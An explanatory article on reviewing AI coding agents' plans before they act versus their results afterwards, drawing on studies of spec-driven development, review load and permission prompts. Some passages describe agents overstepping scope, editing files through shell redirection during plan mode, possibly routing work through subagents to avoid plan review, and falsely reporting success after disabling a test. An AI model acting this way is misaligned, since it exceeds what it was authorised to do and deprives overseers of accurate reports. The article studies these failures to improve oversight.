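# Reviewing an AI agent's plan before it acts, or its results afterwards

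## What are the two ways of reviewing an agent's work, and how does each run?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor, a command line or a web browser. Programmers now delegate whole code changes to agents, from reading the existing code to testing the new version. A person can review the agent's plan beforehand or its results afterwards. In a plan-first workflow, the agent may read and propose a plan, which lists the steps it intends to take on the task, but it may not change anything until a person approves the plan. In after-the-fact review, the agent does the work and a person then examines the output, with or without a record of how the agent produced it. Some people do both on the same task.

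Either way, the person deals with the agent through a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, shows it the results and decides which actions need permission. The model only produces text, so to edit a file it outputs a request, which the harness carries out, refuses or refers to a person. This makes approval gates possible, which are points where work stops until a person approves going on.

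### One small task

Suppose a company runs a web application that keeps its users logged in indefinitely. A developer wants the application to log them out after 30 minutes and types a one-line request to an agent, "add a 30-minute session expiry." A session is the period during which the application remembers who a user is. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expiry rule to illustrate how documents and code diverge. The rest of the application is invented.

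The core of the change might look like this:

```
- SESSION_LIFETIME = None
+ SESSION_LIFETIME = minutes(30)
```

Programmers call this display a diff. A minus sign marks each removed line, and a plus sign marks each added line.

Even this short request leaves open when the 30 minutes start, so either the developer or the agent has to decide. They could run from login, which may end a busy user's session halfway through a form, or from the user's last action, which makes only idle users log in again.

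Between the request and the merge (the moment at which the new code joins the main version of the application), a person can look at:

1. the request itself, before sending it;
2. any questions the agent asks in return;
3. the plan or specification, while the code is still untouched;
4. single actions, each time the harness stops to ask permission;
5. the run in progress, which the developer can watch and interrupt;
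6. the finished diff, the test results and the agent's summary;
7. the pull request, a proposed set of code changes that colleagues or automated reviewers examine before the merge.

Plan-first workflows put their main gate at the plan or specification. After-the-fact review relies on the finished diff and the pull request.

### Plan mode

Several coding products offer the plan-first workflow as a "plan mode". In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the developer turns it on with a keystroke or by typing `/plan` before the request. The agent then reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan, while the harness blocks edits to the source code.

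For the session task, the agent would look for the setting that controls session length and any other code that handles sessions. It might then ask the developer whether the clock starts at login or at the last request. If the developer says the last request, a usable plan could have four steps: set the lifetime to 30 minutes, renew it on every request, send users with an expired session to the login page, and add tests for requests that arrive 29 and 31 minutes after the previous one.

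Products differ in how much structure they give this document. Cortex Code Desktop, the agent described in Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*, has full access by default and read-only access while planning. Its plans have four fixed parts: the context the agent found, an ordered list of typically three to eight steps, a way to verify the work, and the three to five most important files. The verification part deserves a close look because the test at 31 minutes is the first place the plan specifies an observable result.

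When the plan is ready, Claude Code offers the developer three choices. The developer can approve the plan and let the agent proceed in auto mode, where a second model, rather than the developer, screens the agent's actions; approve it and confirm each edit individually; or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. A keyboard shortcut also opens the plan in a text editor, where the developer can correct it directly. Shift+Tab, which cycles through the modes elsewhere, approves the plan at this prompt, so a developer can approve a plan by accident.

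The sequence in Cursor's *Plan Mode* is nearly the same. The agent asks questions, researches the code and drafts a plan, then the developer edits the plan through chat or in the file and clicks to start the build. OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends plan mode to most users of its Codex agent so that the agent can gather context and ask questions before implementation. In xAI's *Plan Mode*, the approval screen also lets the developer comment on single lines of the plan and approve it with those comments still pending.

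Developers who rely on plan mode to prevent unwanted changes need to know how strictly it blocks editing, which varies by product. Claude Code makes an exception for interactive terminal sessions in which the user has made "bypass permissions" available, a setting that removes nearly all checks. xAI warns that its plan mode restricts the edit tools but not the command line, so a command can still change a file by redirecting output into it. Snowflake describes a stricter block, under which its agent cannot modify any files during planning and can run only read-only commands and database queries. Products also differ in whether the block applies to subagents, the helper agents that a main agent can start. It doesn't in xAI's product, but it does in Claude Code because, according to Anthropic, the agent could otherwise get around the plan review by handing the work to a helper.

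All of these companies advise against planning every task. In its guide to Claude Code, Anthropic recommends skipping the plan if you could describe the diff in one sentence, as with fixing a typo, adding a log line or renaming a variable. It recommends planning when the developer is uncertain about the approach, when the change touches several files or when the code is unfamiliar. Cursor suggests skipping the plan for quick changes and for tasks the developer has done many times before. xAI's exceptions include obvious bug fixes, formatting and any clear change with only one possible path. Snowflake's agent does not switch to planning when the user has given clear and specific instructions.

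The session task is a borderline case. "Set the session lifetime to 30 minutes" is one sentence, so by Anthropic's rule the developer could go straight to the code. But the sentence is that short only because it doesn't say whether the 30 minutes start at login or at the last action, and xAI and Cursor both name unclear requirements as a reason to plan. The one-sentence rule works well only when the developer already knows what the diff should contain, not just what to ask for.

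A plan can still be useful after approval. When the agent builds something the developer did not want, Cursor suggests reverting the changes, making the plan more specific and running it again, which it says is often faster than fixing a partly correct result through further prompts. Cursor is a vendor and gives no measurements to support this, but the claim is plausible because the agent can easily redo the coding once the developer has worked out what the plan lacked.

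### Approving a plan and approving an action

Plan approval is different from the permission prompts that the same products show. A permission prompt is a request to approve a single action, such as running a command or writing to a file, and it can appear with or without a plan.

Anthropic describes how its harness decides each such request in software built on Claude Code. The harness first runs any hooks, which are small scripts attached by the developer that can refuse the action. It then checks rules that deny certain actions, rules that require asking, the session's permission mode, and rules that allow certain actions. If none of these settles the request, it goes to a function supplied by the developer, which can ask a person. In some modes, very few requests reach a person. Since version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode unless the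 user has chosen otherwise. In auto mode, the classifier (the second, screening model) reviews actions in place of permission prompts.

When a developer approves a plan in Claude Code, that choice also sets the permission mode for the work that follows, which determines how many approval prompts will appear. With xAI's agent, a user who has chosen to approve every action automatically still gets to review the plan.

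The plan sets the scope, meaning what the developer has authorised the agent to change or do, while the permission system limits how the agent can do it. Neither can replace the other. A permission rule typically matches a tool, a command or a file path, so a rule that allows an edit setting the expiry to 30 minutes also allows one setting it to 60, because both edits use the same tool on the same file. Approving a plan of four sensible steps does not mean the developer has examined the command the agent uses to clear old session records from a live database.

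### Starting from a specification

Spec-driven development moves the review earlier and adds more documents to it. A specification, or spec, is a document that states what the finished work must do and, often, how to build it. The spec is written first, usually followed by a design and a task list, and the code must conform to it. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) divides the work into four phases: specify what the software should do, plan how to build it, implement it in small pieces, and validate the code against the spec.

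The session task would then produce three short documents. The requirements specify that the application ends a session after 30 minutes without a request from the user. They also include acceptance criteria, the conditions under which the result counts as correct. In this case, a request after 29 minutes succeeds, and a request after 31 minutes leads to the login page. The design specifies where the application will store the time of the last request. The task list breaks the coding into steps for the agent to work through. This is a lot of process for a two-line change, but it might not be for a new payment system.

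The principle that a specification should come before the code is much older than agents. Agarwal and colleagues follow it through five decades of software engineering, along with the standing complaints that specs take effort to write, go out of date and are hard to trace to the code that satisfies them. Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, describe the Agile methods of the late 1990s as a reaction against heavy planning. They argue that software engineering is now moving back towards it because agents make implementation easy and engineers see less of the code. An agent can also read ordinary prose, so a spec no longer needs a formal notation.

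The practice has spread fast. Agarwal and colleagues collected 470,795 spec files from 73,030 public repositories (project folders with their full history) on the code-hosting site GitHub, and 99.7% of the files date from 2025 or later. The repository count overstates how widely the practice has spread, since 13,749 repositories come from a single account that generates apps automatically.

The approval step can work quite differently from one tool to another. Agarwal and colleagues compared the official documentation of four tools: Kiro (Amazon), Spec Kit (GitHub), OpenSpec (Fission AI) and Conductor, which runs with Google's Gemini command-line agent. They read the last versions before July 2026, except for Kiro, whose documentation they read in October.

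| Tool | What a person must approve | Where design detail goes | What becomes of the spec | How the tool checks the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | The work so far, between phases | Design file | One spec per feature, which the team updates | Optional tests derived from the requirements |
| Spec Kit | No separate approval; the user runs each step | Plan file | The team decides | On request, for each change |
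| OpenSpec | Nothing | Design file | A current spec plus a record of every change | On request, for each change |
| Conductor | The spec, the plan and each phase | Plan file | Archived or deleted after review | Tests written first, and a manual check in each phase |

Conductor would require the developer working on the session task to approve the spec, the plan and every phase. With OpenSpec, the same change could go from proposal to finished code without any required stops, though the developer could still read everything along the way.

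Spec Kit falls in between, and accounts of it differ. Piskala writes that people review and refine the documents at each phase before going on. Agarwal and colleagues found only that the user runs each step. Both can be true, because a developer who has to type the next command has a chance to read the last document first, and Piskala describes a careful developer who does. A strict gate would require explicit approval, and even then people can approve after a quick skim, as some of the people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed admitted.

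Usage figures are probably weak evidence about approval gates. Kiro's requirements files appear in 12,497 of the repositories and OpenSpec's specs in 8,926, but 13 Kiro repositories and 165 OpenSpec repositories remain after filtering for popularity, an open-source licence and at least ten recorded edits to specs. OpenSpec writes a new file for every change, so its users reach ten edits sooner, whatever they think of being asked for approval.

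In theory, a spec describes the result and a plan describes how to reach it. OpenSpec and Spec Kit explicitly tell users to keep implementation detail out of the spec. But Agarwal and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 specs from the 266 more active repositories, and by its estimate 77.6% contained such detail. Plans, in turn, are sometimes kept as lasting documents. Cursor lets the developer save a plan in the project folder for the team, and a course from Anthropic has engineers feed an approved spec into plan mode and then store the approved plan alongside the code, so that later stages can check the work against it. The main difference in practice is that a plan is used for one task, while a spec may stay in use as the project continues.

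How long it goes on, and with how much authority, is the basis of Piskala's three levels:

- **Spec-first.** The team writes the spec before the code and may abandon it afterwards. Once the session expiry works, nobody has to keep the document.
- **Spec-anchored.** The team maintains the spec for as long as the software lives. If the company later wants 60 minutes, somebody changes the spec and the code together, and tests derived from the spec fail if the two disagree.
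- **Spec-as-source.** People edit only the spec and a program generates the code from it. The developer would change 30 to 60 in the document and regenerate. Carmakers already work this way with control software that they model in Simulink, and a tool called Tessl aims to extend the method to software in general.

Piskala recommends the spec-anchored level for most production systems, based on a practitioner's judgment rather than a measured result. This level requires teams to keep their specs up to date, which teams with public repositories seem to do only partly. Of the spec files Agarwal and colleagues examined, 81.5% have a single recorded edit. Much of this is because OpenSpec archives a separate document for each change, which nobody is meant to revise, and the count also misses edits made before a file was moved. But even among the OpenSpec specs meant to describe the current system,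 47% have only one recorded edit.

### Reviewing the finished work

In the other arrangement, the developer sends the one-line request and works on something else. The agent reads the code, edits it, writes and runs tests, and opens a pull request with the diff, the tests and a prose summary. The reviewer can merge it, ask for changes or reject it.

An agent working unattended needs a way to find out whether it has succeeded. Anthropic advises giving it a check it can run itself, such as a test suite, because otherwise the agent stops when the work looks done and a person has to notice every mistake. The developer can ask for the check in the request, or attach a script that runs it whenever the agent tries to finish and sends the agent back to work if the check fails. If the script blocks the agent from finishing eight times in a row, Claude Code lets it stop anyway, so a finished run doesn't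 prove that the check passed. Anthropic suggests asking for evidence, such as the actual test output, instead of the agent's assurance.

A second agent can read the diff before any person does. Anthropic recommends starting it fresh, with the diff and the criteria but none of the reasoning behind the change. It looks for bugs by default, so a developer who wants it to compare the diff with a plan must tell it to and name the plan. Anthropic cautions that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even in sound work, and that trying to address all of them leads to over-engineering.

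A person then reviews the work. In the session task, the summary might read "Sessions now expire after 30 minutes", which is true whether the clock starts at login or at the last action. To find out which the agent chose, the reviewer has to look for a line that renews the session on each request. If the agent chose login, there is no such line, and the diff won't reveal that it's missing because a diff shows only the lines that changed. Without an approved plan to check against, a reviewer who has only the original request must think of the missing step unprompted.

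The usual argument against reviewing only at the end is that rework comes late. Anthropic's course contrasts plan mode with the traditional approach, in which the reviewer first sees the finished diff, when rework is slow. But agents have also made rework easier, as Anthropic argues in its own guide. Claude Code takes a snapshot of the files before each change, so a developer can let the agent try something risky and rewind if it fails. The snapshots cover only edits the agent makes with its editing tools, not changes made through the command line or by outside programs, so rewinding won't restore a cleared database table. Reviewing afterwards makes most sense when everything the agent does along the way is easy to undo.

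Some products include both reviews in one run. In Replit's agent, the user can revise a plan, cancel it, or approve it and have the agent build it in the background. By default, the background task then waits for the user to review and apply its changes.

### How practitioners combine the two

Between May and September 2026, Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners of spec-driven development, eight of whom had built and released tools for it. They sorted the workflows into three types by where a human checks the agent's work.

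Seven of the participants approved every phase. They took each change through a tool's steps, approved each document in turn, and in some cases also read the resulting code. With this approach, the developer of the session task would see the requirements, the design and the task list before the agent wrote any code.

Ten approved the spec and then let agents implement it with little supervision, relying on automated tests, pre-merge checks, and other agents as reviewers. Working this way, the developer would choose between login and last action in the spec and might never look at the two changed lines.

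Three specified the whole system before anyone wrote code, sometimes over months. Session expiry would then be one of hundreds of rules, decided along with those for the login page, the mobile app and the privacy policy.

The remaining participant is not listed under any of the three types. People who only used the tools were split between the first two types, while those who built them mostly followed the second or third. The interviewees were volunteers and likely keener on the method than most developers, so the counts are evidence that these workflows exist, but not of how common they are. Still, the largest group treats plan-first review as a reason to skip most human checking later. These people exercise nearly all their judgment through the spec, so much depends on how closely they read it and whether the agent follows it.

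### Drift and decay

An approved document and the code can diverge in two ways. Agarwal and colleagues call the first implementation drift, where the agent departs from the spec while carrying it out. For example, the spec may set the expiry at 30 minutes, but the agent writes code that waits 60. The agent may also do extra work, which goes beyond the spec's scope but need not contradict any line of it. One participant described an agent that "starts doing all kinds of stuff that I didn't ask it to do". Agents can depart from plans too, and researchers who study this use the term plan compliance for how closely an agent's recorded actions match the steps it was given and their order.

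The second is spec decay, in which the agent builds exactly what the spec required but the code later changes. Suppose users complain about the 30-minute limit and the company deliberately raises it to 60. If nobody updates the spec, the next agent to read it may change the limit back to 30, as if fixing a bug. A change can also make other specs outdated, including ones nobody had in mind when making it. For example, the spec for a payment page may assume that a customer's session lasts at least as long as the bank's confirmation takes. A change to the expiry rule can make that assumption false without touching the payment code.

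Eight of the 21 participants described drift and seven described decay. Drift happens while the agent does the work, so a reviewer can look for it by comparing the pull request's diff with the approved document. Decay builds up afterwards, through changes that may each have looked fine in their own review. An urgent repair that skips the spec can easily cause it.

Once there has been time for either the agent to drift from the spec or the spec to go out of date, the two problems look identical, because in both cases the spec has 30 and the code has 60. An automated comparison can report the mismatch but, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, it cannot determine which side is wrong. The project's history may help. If the 60 entered the code in the same change that first implemented the spec, the agent probably drifted and the code needs fixing. A later change made specifically to set the value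 to 60 suggests that the spec is out of date. If the history is unclear, somebody has to remember what the company wanted.

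## Where does each put human attention?

Approving a plan directs attention to it only if the developer reads it. The best source on whether developers read plans is Agarwal and colleagues' study of spec-driven development. They coded 154 Reddit posts and comments, 99 of them relevant to the practice, interviewed the 21 practitioners for a median of 55 minutes, and analysed the 36,890 spec files in the 266 more active repositories. The posts and interviews are evidence of what people say they do, while the spec files show what they left in their repositories. One researcher did the initial coding of each interview or post, and nobody measured agreement between coders, so the small counts are approximate.

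### How closely people read specs

Reading habits were clear from the interviews for 19 of the 21 participants. Seven read specs in full, seven skimmed them or read them partly, and five left the review mainly to other agents, for example by asking a second model to look for gaps. Four of the seven full readers had built spec tools. Of the 13 participants who only used such tools, three read specs in full. Full readers typically worked in organisations where product managers, senior engineers and tech leads reviewed specs together, so the workplace may explain the habit as well as the role of builder or user does.

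Close reading matters most for the ten participants who approve a spec and then let agents implement it with little supervision. The paper's appendices list participants by workflow and, separately, by reading habit. Matching the two lists shows that three of the ten read the spec in full, three read it partially, and three delegate the reading. The paper doesn't record a habit for the tenth. So at least six of the ten do not fully read the spec, which is their main check. Of the seven participants who approve every phase, three read in full, three read partially, and one delegates, so they are not obviously more careful.

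Reading only part of a spec can be reasonable, because the problem statement, key decisions and acceptance criteria describe the intent, while much of the rest is background for the agent. In the session task, a developer could skip the paragraph on where the application stores the time and still see from the acceptance criteria that a request after 31 minutes must lead to the login page. But nearly all the participants had agents draft their specs, so a skimmed spec may contain decisions that the agent made and no person noticed.

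In the repositories, 98.3% of spec files with a recorded history have a single author, and in 63% of repositories only one person has ever edited a spec. Bots wrote 68.5% of the 1,731 inline comments on specs. Most of the 545 human comments were replies. Only 112 opened a discussion, and these were in 31 of the 266 repositories.

The 98.3% figure is a poor measure of solitary work because most of the files have only one recorded edit, so a second author had little chance to appear. People can also discuss specs in meetings or chats, but very little human discussion happens where the specs are stored.

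### Who finds planning lighter, and who heavier

Many participants said that planning takes more tokens (the units of text that models process and vendors bill for), time and thought, but saves rework later. The most specific figures come from a Reddit post by a team that compared spec-driven work with direct prompting. Its spec-driven runs typically used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long, and the team could not prove that the code was better. This was one team's informal comparison, so the ratios may not hold elsewhere.

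Participants disagreed about mental load, mostly according to whether they built tools or used them. Five reported less review and cognitive effort, and four of those were makers. Six reported heavier review or very large pull requests, and five of those were users. One maker and one user reported both.

The most likely explanation is that the two groups read different things. Some makers read a concise spec instead of the code, which saves effort as long as the spec is shorter and they do skip the code. Several users got long specs from agents, and some then reviewed the code as well. Most makers keep implementation detail out of their specs, while most users include at least some. Spec length also depends on the tool. In the repositories, the median spec is 290 words with Conductor and 1,286 with Spec Kit, not counting any separate design or task documents. A 1,286-word spec for the two-line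 session change would take far longer to read than the diff.

Makers also designed their tools around their own habits and have a reason to favor those tools. All of these accounts are self-reports, which are weaker evidence on mental load than a controlled experiment that measures it.

Some of the effort is useful before the agent writes any code. Several participants learned from reading an agent's draft how the agent had understood them and what they had not yet decided. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come more from making the developer work out the goal than from giving the agent a spec. If so, a plan mode that asks good questions should provide much of the same benefit. Eighteen of the 21 participants thought specs made agents more reliable, but they could not separate the effect of specs from improvements in the models.

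Nearly all participants relied on agent-written tests to check the code. Eleven set the acceptance criteria or defined the tests themselves, and eight described verification as hard or unsolved, but only two were in both groups. The researchers take this as a sign that human effort may be better spent defining correct behaviour than inspecting code line by line. This is only an association, and criteria may be easier to write for projects that are easier to verify.

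### Review when output doubles

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers used Cursor and later Claude Code. The latest model they used by the end of that period was Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. The company did not limit spending on these tools, so the researchers regard the gains as an upper bound for the industry.

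| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

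Output per active developer therefore rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, though AI use may not account for all of the increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months, their main estimate of the gain was 1.46 times.

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share with a human comment fell from 39% to 21%, so about 1.7 times as many pull requests still got one, which is close to the growth in reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as though reviewers had a fixed amount of close attention to give, and the additional work got a quick approval or an automated review.

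Review also became thinner for code without the company's AI label. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those with and without the label were about equally likely to get a human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public repositories of 224 organisations, where the pattern was similar. Human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, and the rate for those without traceable AI use fell until it matched the rate for those with it. This suggests that reviewers gave less attention, though longer AI-written changes would also lower the rate.

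Estimates vary widely for how much AI-assisted open-source code is merged without anyone else reviewing it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of the merged pull requests that a person wrote with AI had received no outside review or comment. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculates a rate for each project first, and finds that the median project merges almost nothing without review. Both can be true if a minority of projects produce most of the unreviewed changes. Projects that skip review also seem to do so more often for some kinds of change, since 69% of the agents' test changes were merged unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes.

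### What a flat revert rate can show

Quality at the company did not visibly drop sharply. The share of pull requests that merged fell modestly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) declined slightly.

The merge rate is weak evidence because the review itself had changed, and when reviewers approve more work without comment, more of it merges whether it is good or bad. Reverts are more informative because they happen after the merge. If lighter review had let through many changes that immediately broke the product, developers should have had to undo more of them. He and colleagues also looked for later repairs. In the week after an AI-labelled pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other work, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. These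 developers were busier in general, and there was no clear sign of extra repair work.

But a revert requires somebody to notice the fault and decide to undo the whole change. If the agent started the 30-minute clock at login, busy users would lose half-filled forms. The company might get complaints weeks later and add a line that renews the session. That would count as a bug fix, not a revert, and if nobody complained, the fault would not be counted at all. The researchers estimate that, at the usage level of April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for all pull requests and 1.4 times for reverts. They had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they cannot tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

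The revert rate also doesn't measure undiscovered security holes, code that will be hard to change next year, or what colleagues learn about the system by reviewing each other's work. It may have stayed flat because the automated reviewers replaced the human ones well, or because human comments never prevented many reverts, and the rate alone doesn't show which. The evidence rules out a sudden, obvious drop in quality, but not a slow one.

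### Approving actions one at a time

Permission prompts take attention during the run, between the plan and the result. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval of each action by default. Over the same range of experience, users went from interrupting the agent in about 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work from the agent's start to its next stop.

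Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The numbers fit that interpretation, but they have other possible explanations. A user who approves actions individually can stop the agent by refusing one, while a user on automatic approval has to interrupt, so interruptions could rise without more supervision. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it before their 750th session. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), but 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the same figures under a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", which is fair because they don't interrupt about 91% of turns.

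The case against asking users to approve every action is that people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them (approval fatigue). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts that figure at 97% and reports that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern safe, routine commands, and users may reject a plan only because they want to refine it. Still, the gap suggests that people consider plans more carefully than they consider prompts.

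On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, with other customers to follow. To justify the change, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a staged environment. Once per session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and let through six that testers had refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

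Anthropic was testing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted runs. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they were not protecting their own code or their employer's data. A developer on a live system might well be more careful. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

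An earlier test by Anthropic had less favourable results. The company collected 52 real cases in which its agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and the checker, then running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. Anthropic says the mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

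Auto mode also leaves most of the agent's work unreviewed. The agent can edit files inside the project folder without calling the checker, because the user can inspect and undo those edits later. People don't have to read dozens of commands, but somebody still has to read the plan or the diff.

### Reading, waiting and remembering

When a person must approve the plan first, nothing gets built until they return, whereas review afterwards leaves finished work waiting. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer than comparable ones to go from the first human review to the merge. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from start to finish before volume rose, more than 114 hours at the peak, and still more than about 73 hours in 2026. The figure for all the company's pull requests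 recovered because more of them bypassed this queue.

Planning can also let people answer more of an agent's questions in one sitting. Anthropic reports that when Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request. In the session task, a developer can answer one such question, "from login or from the last request?", while writing the plan or be called back to answer it later. Planning can't prevent every interruption, since some questions arise only when a test fails or a password is missing.

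The longer the gap between request and review, the more of the task a reviewer has to remember. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, hardly long enough to start anything else. But by early January 2026, about one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes. A developer who has spent that time on other work must recall what the request was for, what the options were and why one was chosen. A colleague who opens the pull request the next day has to learn all of this for the first time. None of these studies measured how long this takes, so any estimate of when each kind of review is worth the effort has to assume a figure.

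An approved plan or spec can spare the reviewer some of this work if it records the reasons for a decision. But Agarwal and colleagues found that most archived change records are agents' descriptions of what changed, with little about why. The record for the session task might include the rule that the clock restarts on every request but omit the half-filled forms that led the developer to choose it.

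## Which errors show in a plan, and which only in the result?

Reviewers can find only the errors that are present in what they read, however carefully they read it. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so reviewers can spot a wrong intention there, but not a coding mistake, because the agent hasn't written the code yet.

### Eight errors in one task

Each row below describes a separate attempt at the session task in which one thing goes wrong. A correct attempt follows the four-step plan, in which every request restarts the 30-minute period.

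| Error | What happens in the session task | Where it can first show |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood goal | The agent starts the clock at login, so busy users lose their work | The plan, if it states when the clock starts |
| Missing requirement | Nobody considers what happens to a half-filled form when the session ends | The plan, but only as a gap; otherwise a user's complaint |
| Poor design | The application writes to its main database on every request, which slows down every page | The plan, if it names the storage; otherwise heavy traffic |
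| Excessive scope | The agent also rewrites the login page | The plan, if the agent intended this from the start; otherwise the diff |
| False assumption about the code | The agent assumes that all requests pass through one function, but those from the mobile app bypass it | The plan, for a reader who knows the code; otherwise a test with the mobile app |
| Faulty implementation | The code renews each session before checking whether it has expired, so no session ever expires | The diff, or the test at 31 minutes |
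| Departure from the plan | The agent skips the step that sends users to the login page, so they get an error message | The diff, next to the plan |
| False claim of success | The summary reports that all tests pass, but the agent disabled the one at 31 minutes | The test files, or a fresh run of the full set |

The entries for the plan apply only if the plan is specific. A reader could approve a vague plan, such as "Add session expiry and test it", without learning when the clock starts or where the application stores the time.

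A missing requirement is especially hard to see in a plan because the reader has nothing to object to. Spec writers can make some gaps visible, though. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied the specs and plans of 114 open-source repositories and derived 40 writing practices from the best of them. One is to mark undecided points with a label such as "needs clarification", and another is to list what the feature will not cover. A line in the plan like "no change to how forms are saved" would make the reader much more likely to think of the half-filled form.

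Listing the limits of the work can also change what the agent does. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a pilot by Qu and colleagues with 76 pairs of harmless tasks, run on Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6. The agent never acted outside the request when the prompt ended with a statement of what was authorised and what was out of scope. Without that statement, it acted outside the request in 17.1% of runs. So a developer who writes "do not touch the login page" into the plan may prevent that error as well as make it easier to spot.

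A false assumption about the code is hard to spot in a plan because it reads the same as a true one. Only a reviewer who knows that the mobile app bypasses the session handler would object to the line "All requests pass through the session handler." The agent can reduce this risk by reading more of the code before it plans. But some facts emerge only when the software runs, such as how the application behaves under load or what an outside service returns when it fails. Plan review won't reveal these unless the reviewer has learned them from earlier work.

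### What a finished result leaves out

The main advantage of a result is that people can run it. They can send a request after 31 minutes and see whether it leads to the login page, whatever the agent intended.

But the diff contains only the design the agent chose. Suppose it considered storing the time of the last request in the user's browser, and rejected this because users could alter the value. None of that appears in the code, so a reviewer may waste time on the same idea, or a later agent may adopt it. Planning is the natural time to compare design alternatives, but none of the 21 practitioners whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed described a tool that presents them or records the rejected ones. The first document in Abdo and Brom's own workflow does record rejected options, along with the decision, its consequences and an observable sign that it is time to reconsider.

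A diff doesn't show omissions either. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a pair of case studies in online banking, found that the AI sometimes silently dropped tasks or whole sections once a spec grew past a few pages.

Finally, reviewing the result may be too late to prevent harm. To test the new expiry rule, the agent might delete the session records in the live database, which would log out every customer. The command would not appear in the diff, and finding it in the run's log the next day would not restore customers' half-finished orders. Reviewing the plan could prevent this only if the plan mentioned the deletion. If the agent decided on it during the run, only a permission check or someone watching could still stop it.

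### A large change with no human code review

Abenhaïm (2026), in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, counts how many corrections came before the code and how many after. He had an agent change a 717,725-line program, itself an AI coding agent that runs inside a code editor. Closing the panel of a running AI request used to kill the request. He wanted the request to continue in the background, so that reopening the panel would show everything as though it had never closed. Much of the program relied on the panel staying open, and no existing test described the new behaviour.

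The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, worked in this order:

1. It wrote a spec from Abenhaïm's request and one exchange about scope.
2. In 14 separate sessions, it compared the spec with the existing source code and corrected the spec.
3. It wrote the code from the frozen spec in about 2 hours and 22 minutes.
4. It fixed the errors that the compiler and the unit tests revealed.
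5. In 17 more sessions, it compared the code with the frozen spec and corrected the code, stopping after two sessions in a row with no findings.

Abenhaïm confirmed the scope, skimmed the first spec and decided when to move on. Nobody read the code, and nobody ran the program until the last of the 17 sessions was over.

The agent made 201 corrections, about 85 to the spec and 116 to the code. Twenty-five of the spec corrections are estimates, because the records of five sessions were lost and Abenhaïm counted each of those sessions as five corrections.

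The 116 corrections to the code came after the agent had dealt with the compiler errors and failing tests, so they fixed faults in code that built and passed its tests. They outnumbered the faults the agent had found in 14 rounds on the spec. The number of affected files also grew, from 110 in the first spec to 160 after the agent compared that spec with the source code and found dependencies it had missed, and then to 189 in the finished change. Reading the existing code therefore corrected many false assumptions before the agent wrote any new code, but 29 files came up only during the coding and the checks that followed.

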